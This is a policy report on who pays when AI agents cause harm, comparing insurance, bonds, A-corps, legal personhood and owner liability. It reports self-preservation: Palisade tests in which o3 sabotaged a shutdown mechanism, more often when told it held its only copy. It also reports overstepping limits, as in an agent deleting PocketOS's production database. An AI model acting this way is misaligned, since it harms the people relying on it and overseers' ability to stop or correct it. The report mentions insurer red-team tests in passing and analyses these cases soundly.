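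Verisk defines generative AI broadly, as a system trained on data that can create content or responses, including text and code. That definition clearly includes coding agents. If an agent's message leads a scrap dealer to destroy a neighbor's equipment, the insurer will probably argue that this loss also arose out of generative AI. The firm could reply that the dealer's truck did the damage, and courts usually read unclear exclusions in the customer's favor.

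The exclusions make little difference to the incidents that have attracted most attention. Verisk's standard general liability form already says that electronic data is not physical property, so a policy using it would not have paid for PocketOS's deleted database. The exclusions will matter more as agents begin to control machinery, order medicines and direct contractors. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley drafted a much wider exclusion, which applies to almost any use of AI, for policies that protect directors and professionals. If many insurers adopted similar wording, doctors and lawyers could lose the cover that now pays their patients and clients.

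### Policies sold for AI errors

Other insurers sell cover for the same risk. Since 2018, the German reinsurer Munich Re has sold cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian start-up, began offering a policy backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. It pays a company's legal costs and damages if someone sues over an AI tool that performed worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, another start-up, sells insurance for agents together with a certificate. To get the certificate, an agent must pass an audit against the company's own standard and repeated tests designed to make it leak data or misuse its tools. Advertised limits for the newer policies have reached tens of millions of dollars, far more than the liability caps in developers' terms.

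Insurance that pays only when an agent's performance drops can leave out the most obvious losses. Suppose an insurer finds that an agent handles 95 percent of tasks correctly and agrees to cover losses from errors once the rate falls below 90 percent. At 95 percent, the agent still gets one task in 20 wrong, and if one of those errors deletes a database, the policy does not pay. PocketOS's agent presumably performed no worse than usual that Friday, so this kind of policy would probably not have covered the loss. A deployer worried about rare disasters needs a policy that covers a single error, even if the agent's average performance has not dropped.

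The result also depends on what the insurer tests. If every test question is neutral, an agent can score 95 percent and still do badly when users suggest a wrong answer, as Gemini 3.1 Pro did on command-line tasks. An insurer could add such suggestions to its tests at little cost.

### Why shared models worry insurers

Insurance works best when customers' losses have little to do with one another. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1 percent chance of causing a $100,000 loss in a year. The expected total is

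1,000 × 1% × $100,000 = $1 million.

If the errors are independent, the standard deviation, a measure of how much the total varies from year to year, is

$100,000 × √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ $315,000.

Now suppose all the agents run on one model, and there is a 1 percent chance each year that a single flaw makes all of them fail. The expected total is still $1 million a year, but in 99 years out of 100 the insurer pays nothing, and in the remaining year it pays $100 million.

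| | Independent errors | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Expected yearly loss | $1 million | $1 million |
| Standard deviation | $315,000 | $9.9 million |
| Funds needed to pay all claims in 998 years out of 1,000 | About $2 million | $100 million |
| Premium per agent, without running costs | $1,080 | $8,920 |

The premiums assume that investors want an extra 8 percent a year on money they keep available for claims. If errors are independent, the insurer needs about $1 million beyond the expected loss, which adds $80 per agent. If the agents share a flaw, it needs $99 million beyond the expected loss, which adds $7,920 per agent. Few deployers would pay $8,920 to insure an expected loss of $1,000. An insurer could instead cap its total payout for any one flaw at $10 million, but then each customer would recover only $10,000 of its $100,000 loss.

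An insurer might also hope that the bad year won't come. European rules require insurers to hold enough money to survive all but the worst year in 200. If the chance of a shared flaw were one in 1,000, an insurer could meet this requirement without holding the $100 million, charge low premiums for years, and then fail when all its customers needed it.

Real agents lie somewhere between these two cases. The publicized deletions have mostly depended on the individual customer's setup, such as the token on PocketOS's machine, so they look fairly independent of one another. But a developer can change a model for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed about 8.5 million computers. One estimate put the direct losses of America's largest companies at $5.4 billion and the insured share at 10 to 20 percent.

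Insurers can reduce the risk that one flaw leads to many claims at once by covering agents that run on different models, but there are only a few leading developers. Making the developer pay would transfer this risk without reducing it. A flaw that cost 163,000 customers $100,000 each would cause losses equal to Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026, which EconoTimes puts at $16.3 billion.

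### Compulsory insurance and public backstops

A legislature could require deployers to carry insurance, as most countries require of drivers. In 2020 the European Parliament proposed this for high-risk AI systems, together with strict liability of up to €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property and certain other losses, but the proposal never became law. Compulsory insurance would help most when a deployer has few assets and the victim is a third party. It would not have helped PocketOS unless the law also required companies to insure their own data.

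Mandatory insurance works only if insurers are willing to sell it. At a premium of $8,920, a deployer that gains $5,000 a year from its agent would have to stop using it, even if the agent's expected harm was only $1,000. Legislators could require less cover, but victims of serious accidents would then receive less compensation.

Governments have handled similar problems by taking on part of the largest losses. American nuclear operators must buy $500 million of private insurance for each site. If an accident costs more, all operators contribute to a second fund of roughly $16 billion, and Congress decides how to handle losses above that. The shared fund gives every operator a reason to care how safely the others run their plants. A similar fund could give AI developers the same incentive, although they can't inspect one another's models as easily.

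Suppose the government pays whatever a shared flaw costs above $20 million. The insurer in the example then needs $20 million instead of $100 million, and the premium falls from $8,920 to about $1,780. The government takes on an expected cost of

1% × $80 million = $800,000

a year, or $800 per agent. If it charges deployers this amount, they pay about $2,580 in all, which is still far below the private price because the government can borrow after a disaster instead of holding the money in advance. If it charges nothing, taxpayers subsidize every agent by $800, and companies will run more agents than they otherwise would. A backstop with a fee is therefore much easier to defend than a free one, but nobody knows the real probabilities, so the fee would be a guess, and the industry would lobby to keep it low.

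### Whether insurers would enforce safety

Supporters of compulsory insurance expect insurers to act as private regulators. An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to inspect its customers, charge careless ones more and refuse the worst. Insurers have played this role before. In the 1860s, the Hartford Steam Boiler company began inspecting the boilers it insured. A study of American drivers found that they drove about 30 percent more safely while an insurer monitored them. After ransomware attacks became expensive around 2020, many cyber insurers began to require a second proof of identity at login.

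Other evidence is less encouraging. The economists Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that compulsory car insurance in American states reduced the number of uninsured drivers but led to more traffic deaths, presumably because insured drivers had less to lose. The insurance law scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers often do little to prevent accidents. Safety advice is expensive to produce, competitors can copy it, and an insurer can usually protect itself more cheaply by excluding a risk or lowering the coverage limit. Verisk's forms, for example, protect insurers from AI losses without making any agent safer.

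Insurance prices will also be a crude guide to risk for some time. An insurer with 100 customers whose agents each have a 1 percent chance of causing a loss in a given year can expect one claim a year. If the agents were twice as likely to cause a loss, it could expect two, but it would need many years of claims to tell the difference. Developers replace their models within months, so the claims record would be out of date long before then.

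Insurers could do more by requiring precautions already known to work, since that doesn't take years of claims data. They could insist on backups in a separate place, narrow permissions and a delay before deletions become final, and refuse to pay if the customer had switched them off. Any of the three might have prevented the PocketOS disruption or made it much shorter, and an insurer can check for them in a company's settings. Sycophantic errors are harder for insurers to handle, because nobody files a claim for a loss they haven't noticed, so the premium stays low.

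## Proposals to make agents bear costs themselves

Under lawsuits, contracts and insurance, people and companies pay for the damage. Several scholars and engineers want some of the cost to fall on the agent too, or on money set aside in its name. These plans first need a way to trace the agent and tell it apart from its copies, because otherwise nobody could charge it.

### Tracing an agent and telling it from its copies

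*How to Count AIs*, a law paper from March 2026, describes a hypothetical homeowner who lets Claude speed up a slow internet connection. Claude makes 17 copies of itself, consults a service that runs on GPT-7 and sends out cheap Qwen agents to inspect nearby routers. Three months later the FBI comes to the door because the home network has been using a defense contractor's access point without permission. By then the Qwen agents no longer exist, and nobody recognizes the copy of Claude that approved the connection.

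The paper finds two problems in this story, one of thin identity and one of thick identity. Thin identity links each action to a human who can answer for it, much as banks must know who is behind an account. Thick identity picks out the agents themselves by grouping the copies and models that pursue the same goals. The paper shows why this grouping matters with the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna is always blamed for Betty's misbehavior, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, no punishment will change what Betty does. But if each twin is content as long as either of them succeeds, punishing one achieves nothing, and a court has to treat the two as a single agent. The 17 copies of Claude could resemble either pair of twins.

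Thin identity is enough for compensation. Hugging Face lacked it for 11 days in July 2026, and current technical standards don't fully provide it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) points out that these standards can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a system, but not who is legally responsible for it.

Registration could fill that gap when an agent needs the other party's cooperation, because a shop, for example, can refuse an order without a valid signature. It is much weaker against intrusions, since an agent can break into a computer without presenting credentials. An investigator would then need records from whoever supplied the model or the computing power, and there may be none if someone ran an open-weight model at home.

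### The A-corp

The proposed solution to both problems is the algorithmic corporation, or A-corp, a company that humans own and AI systems run. The owners would register the company and disclose who they are. Later changes of ownership would take effect only once the owners had recorded them publicly. The A-corp would have a unique number and a secret digital key, and a public registry would hold a matching key that anyone could use to check its signature. An AI manager would hold the secret key and could give other agents narrower permissions, such as spending up to $100 or only reading network settings.

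The A-corp could own money, computing power and other property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. If its manager let a second agent place orders and that agent bought the wrong goods, the A-corp would have to honor the purchase, because the law would treat the order as the A-corp's own act. A human company can sometimes escape liability by showing that an employee acted outside the job, but an A-corp could not.

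If someone won a judgment against the A-corp, the court could take its assets. Once these ran out, the A-corp could no longer buy computing power and its agents would stop. Its owners would normally lose only what they had put in. However, courts could take the owners' other property if the owners had given the A-corp too little money, mixed its funds with their own or used it to hide a fraud. An owner who ordered the wrongful act would remain liable, as would anyone who had carelessly built the agent.

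*How to Count AIs* argues that too few people would probably register voluntarily. It proposes eventually making registration compulsory for agents that deal with the public, and requiring businesses to check those agents' credentials. The legal change is smaller than it sounds, because Wyoming and Tennessee already recognize companies governed through an algorithm.

### Whether losing assets would deter an agent

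The case for deterrence is that an agent needs money and computing power whatever its goal is. The agents that run an A-corp can therefore be expected to avoid harm that would get it sued, and to give broad permissions only to agents that share its goals. A-corps whose managers chose badly would lose their assets and disappear. Each surviving A-corp would behave like a single agent with consistent goals, so thick identity would emerge without anyone having to look inside the models.

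Making an agent pay for damage itself works only if its goals last as long as a lawsuit. A coding agent that has to fix a login page this afternoon loses nothing from a judgment two years later, because it will have succeeded or failed by then. An agent that manages a warehouse for years on its own budget is a better candidate. But if it works only for its owner's profit, a fine on the owner should influence it in much the same way, just as the purchasing assistants took a fine on their company into account.

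The A-corp therefore makes the most difference when an agent has long-term aims that its owner doesn't share, a situation developers are trying to prevent. Even then, the owner could withdraw the A-corp's money as dividends. *How to Count AIs* acknowledges this and suggests that owners might let a successful AI manager spend some of the money on its own goals. Few owners would want to do that, and it could make the agent harder to control.

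There is little evidence that current models try to protect assets from seizure by a court. The paper offers an online simulation in which readers can change the legal incentives and see how language models respond, but it gives no figures. It also cites tests by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 early runs. Models that resisted shutdown did so more often when the prompt said that the computer held their only copy. Some models will apparently act to keep running, but this does not show that they would act to protect money. In Ozer and Nti's later experiment, the threat of shutdown had no effect on cheating.

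Sycophancy could also lead an agent to give away assets that the theory predicts it would protect. In 2025 Anthropic let a Claude model run a small shop in its office, and customers talked it into discounts until it lost money. Newer models have since done better at this.

### A-corps with little money

An A-corp can hold money for victims even if the risk of losing it doesn't deter the agent. The amount matters because an A-corp with few assets is as judgment-proof as any other company with few assets. In the earlier example, a $300 precaution lowers the yearly chance of a $100,000 loss by one percentage point. Taking that precaution would save an A-corp with $5,000 only $50 a year in expected losses. If the loss occurs, the victim recovers $5,000 and bears the other $95,000. A business with 1,000 agents could limit what victims recover by putting each agent in a separate A-corp.

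According to the paper, registration and funding costs should discourage this, and AT&T has not split itself into millions of subsidiaries. New York's taxi industry is a less reassuring precedent. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a cab sued a man who allegedly held shares in ten companies, each of which owned only two cabs and carried the minimum insurance. The state's highest court refused to hold him personally liable on those facts alone.

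One response is to require a minimum amount of capital. Anything above $30,000 would make the $300 precaution worthwhile, but the victim could still lose almost $70,000. Full compensation would require $100,000 in capital or an insurance policy, which many small users could not afford. The other response is to make owners pay whatever the A-corp cannot. The paper favors limited liability, partly because it would encourage people to register, but says a legislature could remove the limit if experience showed a need. Without the limit, an A-corp would differ little from a rule making owners liable for their agents, except that it would have its own bank account.

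The model's developer usually wouldn't own the A-corp, so a judgment against the A-corp wouldn't directly cost the developer anything. Victims could still sue a careless developer, but someone who has already recovered $35,000 from an A-corp may not want to pay for a second, harder case. The developer would then have less reason to improve the model.

### Bonds and escrow

A bond is money that someone puts up in advance and loses if things go wrong. A company normally provides the money, so the bond doesn't depend on whether the agent cares about money. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) compares bonds for agents with performance bonds in construction, which protect a client whose contractor fails to finish the job. In its scheme, an independent account holds the fee until the work passes an evaluation. If the agent will handle the user's money, the provider also posts collateral and the user can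 buy extra cover. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could deposit computing power instead, though somebody would still have to supply it.

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) presents a working version of agent insurance. An agent's provider promises, for example, that the agent will delete nothing without permission, then deposits a reserve and fixes the payout for a breach. Software records the agent's actions and the user's approvals, and stores a digital fingerprint of the record on a blockchain, a shared ledger that the provider can't secretly alter.

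A user who suspects a breach files a claim with a deposit, which goes to the provider if the claim fails. The provider has three days to send the record to an independent verifier, whose program checks it against the promise. If the provider sends nothing, or has changed the record, the user wins.

Such a promise would have suited Crane's case because a record showing no approval for the deletion would have been enough to support a claim, without any argument about who had been careless. But the payout might have differed greatly from PocketOS's actual loss, and the drivers at the rental counters could not have claimed, because only people registered for a session can.

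In tests, the system caught a violation in 64 percent of the runs that contained one, and in 80 percent after the researchers improved how agents recorded approvals and other relevant facts. These averages make the system look better than it is, because 427 of the 709 runs with violations came from a test of attacks on agents, where the researchers could write promises to fit attacks they already knew, such as a ban on one particular phishing link. In the other tests, on customer service and office work, the system caught 18 percent, or 59 percent with the improved records. It also raised false alarms in about 7 percent of the runs without a violation. In one, the agent had emailed a user's wife at an address that the user had supplied but that was not on the approved list.

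*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) proposes a scheme meant to match the payment to the loss. The agent's operator must first attempt a repair, such as restoring a backup. A bond then covers the remaining loss, using a formula based on facts such as the number of lost records and the length of the outage. If signed records establish the amount and nobody objects during a challenge period, the system pays automatically. Otherwise an arbitrator can decide. The scheme excludes leaked data, irreversible payments and damage to reputation, because the parties cannot reliably limit or measure such losses in advance.

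Their sample contract for databases caps each payout at $1,000 and requires a $10,000 bond, enough to pay ten full claims at once. In a simulation, a bond ten times the cap covered eight simultaneous failures but not 16. With a cap of $100,000, the same rule would tie up $1 million. Victims would have to recover any losses above the cap from another source.

In Hua and colleagues' scheme, if the reserve cannot cover a claim, the claim waits until the provider adds money, which a failing company may never do. A dishonest provider could also deliberately break promises in its own sessions and collect the reserve itself before real customers file claims.

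Bindschaedler and colleagues report that their scheme cut uncompensated harm by about half compared with a system that only checked permissions and restored data. In one simulated run, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. The bond paid for 1,198 units of that reduction, and the rest came from refusing to run some actions. An ordinary escrow account with a trusted company produced the same losses, so the blockchain is useful mainly when the parties can't agree on who should hold the money.

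Some bond proposals would also limit what a victim can claim elsewhere. *Resourced Authority* (2026) proposes destroying the deployer's bond after verified harm, and the deployer would owe nothing further if the agent stayed within its authorized limits. This limit on liability would encourage deployers to join, but a small bond would weaken their reason to take care, as a low contractual cap does for developers. Victims would receive none of the destroyed money, and the proposal's separate compensation is only for harmed people who had objected.

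### Limited legal personhood

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* starts with a harder case, an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers, keeps running after its owner dies and eventually harms someone. The paper compares this agent to a ship whose owner is abroad or hidden behind shell companies. Maritime law lets a claimant sue the ship itself, and a court can seize and sell it to pay the judgment.

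On this view, personhood is a set of rights and duties that a legislature can assign separately. A company can own property but can't vote. New Zealand made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017 without claiming that it was conscious.

An ownerless agent would mainly be given duties, and nobody would have to decide whether it was conscious. It would have to register and hold capital or insurance against the damage it might do. The paper compares this fund to the Roman *peculium*, money that a slave owner let a slave trade with, which capped the owner's liability. The agent could make contracts, and a court could take its money or cancel the registration it needed to do business legally.

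Arresting an AI agent would achieve less than arresting a ship. Arresting a ship is largely a way to make a person appear, because the ship is valuable and has to enter a port, and its owner usually provides a guarantee to get it released. A copy of a free program would fetch nothing at auction, and an ownerless agent has nobody to come forward. A court could take only the agent's registration and whatever money it had left.

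To stop an agent from escaping a judgment by starting again under a new name, the paper suggests a substantial deposit for each identity, non-transferable identities, and a permanent record of which agent created which. These measures would help only if other businesses refused to deal with unregistered agents.

The paper predicts that ownerless agents will become common, but in the best-known incidents so far, someone was operating the agent. PocketOS, Andrew and OpenAI were all running their own agents, and giving each agent legal personhood would have added a defendant with less money than its operator.

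### Laws that deny AI legal status

By contrast, at least nine American states have introduced or passed laws declaring that AI cannot have consciousness, legal personhood or moral status, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Idaho passed one in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. Oklahoma's House of Representatives approved its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, and bills were pending in South Carolina, Washington and Missouri that June.

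Tennessee's legislature passed a bill in April 2026 that excludes AI from the legal definitions of "human being," "life" and "natural person," according to AI Law Wiki's *News State AI Legislation Week April 24 2026* (2026). The wiki's *News Tennessee AI Bills Signed April 2026* (2026) reports that the governor signed it, but The Regulatory Review still listed it as pending two months later.

Ohio's House Bill 469 is more detailed. It would prevent AI systems from owning property, leading a business, marrying or bearing liability, and would hold their users liable, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025). Its sponsor, Representative Claggett, told News From The States that courts should hold the human responsible, "not some machine that somebody hid behind." The bill was still in committee in April 2026, according to the Ohio House of Representatives' *House Bill 469* page.

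A law that excludes AI from the definition of a natural person would not obviously prevent an A-corp, because no corporation is a natural person. Ohio's ban on AI in business leadership probably would prevent one. Bonds could still be used under either kind of law, as long as a company posted them. But neither kind would stop someone from operating an agent through an ordinary company with no money, which is the easier way to avoid paying.

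Giving AI legal status also raises moral objections. Claggett distinguishes humans, as beings made in the image of God, from any synthetic intelligence. Others object on secular grounds. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested that the most advanced robots might become "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause, and more than 150 experts signed an open letter against the idea, partly because they thought it would conflict with human rights. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* offers a possible reply, since ships and companies have legal status without anyone treating them as human.

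The Regulatory Review calls the bans premature and too categorical, and notes that Anthropic describes its own model's moral status as "deeply uncertain". A legislature can avoid much of this dispute by deciding only who pays, since it doesn't have to declare AI nonsentient to make a company liable. If agents turned out to have interests of their own, a fund modeled on Roman slavery would be a troubling way to treat them.

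### A registered owner for every agent

A simpler rule would require a registered person or company to answer for each agent. Blycha and colleagues propose much of the system this rule would need. They would register agents as legal objects attached to identified people or companies, and make registration a condition of taking part in the economy. They warn that strict liability without such a system would discourage companies from using agents, because they could not manage or insure the risk. They list testing this design among the open questions.

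In *The Agent Economy*, Xu (2026) compares holding an agent's sponsor liable, requiring insurance, and having the agent itself post a stake. Xu recommends relying on sponsors at first and moving gradually toward the other two. Liable sponsors would control their agents tightly to limit what they might owe, which is the objection to sponsor liability but an advantage for the people those agents could harm.

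Suppose an agent causes a third party a $100,000 loss, and that the A-corp, the bond and the agent's own fund each hold $10,000.

| Arrangement | What the third party can collect under it |
|---|---|
| A-corp | $10,000, or more if a court makes the owner pay |
| Bond for the agent's users | Nothing |
| Agent with limited personhood | $10,000 |
| Registered owner, strictly liable | $100,000, if the owner can pay |

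In each case, the third party might have other claims, such as one against a careless developer. The result in the last row also depends on who the owner is, because a registered owner could be a shell company with $5,000. This rule therefore needs minimum capital or compulsory insurance as much as the A-corp does.

*How to Count AIs* argues against relying on owner liability alone, because owners can't prevent everything their agents do. If a Walmart employee commits murder, the law punishes the employee and doesn't rely only on Walmart to prevent such crimes. But fear of prison can deter an employee, while it is uncertain whether a threat of punishment would deter an agent. Owners who are strictly liable can also limit the harm by using agents less.

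*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* raises two further objections. Owners may argue that they did not control or foresee what the agent did, and some owners will be dead or impossible to find. Strict liability largely answers the first. For the second, a legislature could require cloud hosts to suspend an agent when its registration lapses or its owner dies, until an heir or buyer takes responsibility for it. The requirement would not work for an agent on a private computer or with a foreign host that ignored it. In those cases, a court might find some money in the agent's own account, and limited personhood could make that money easier to seize.
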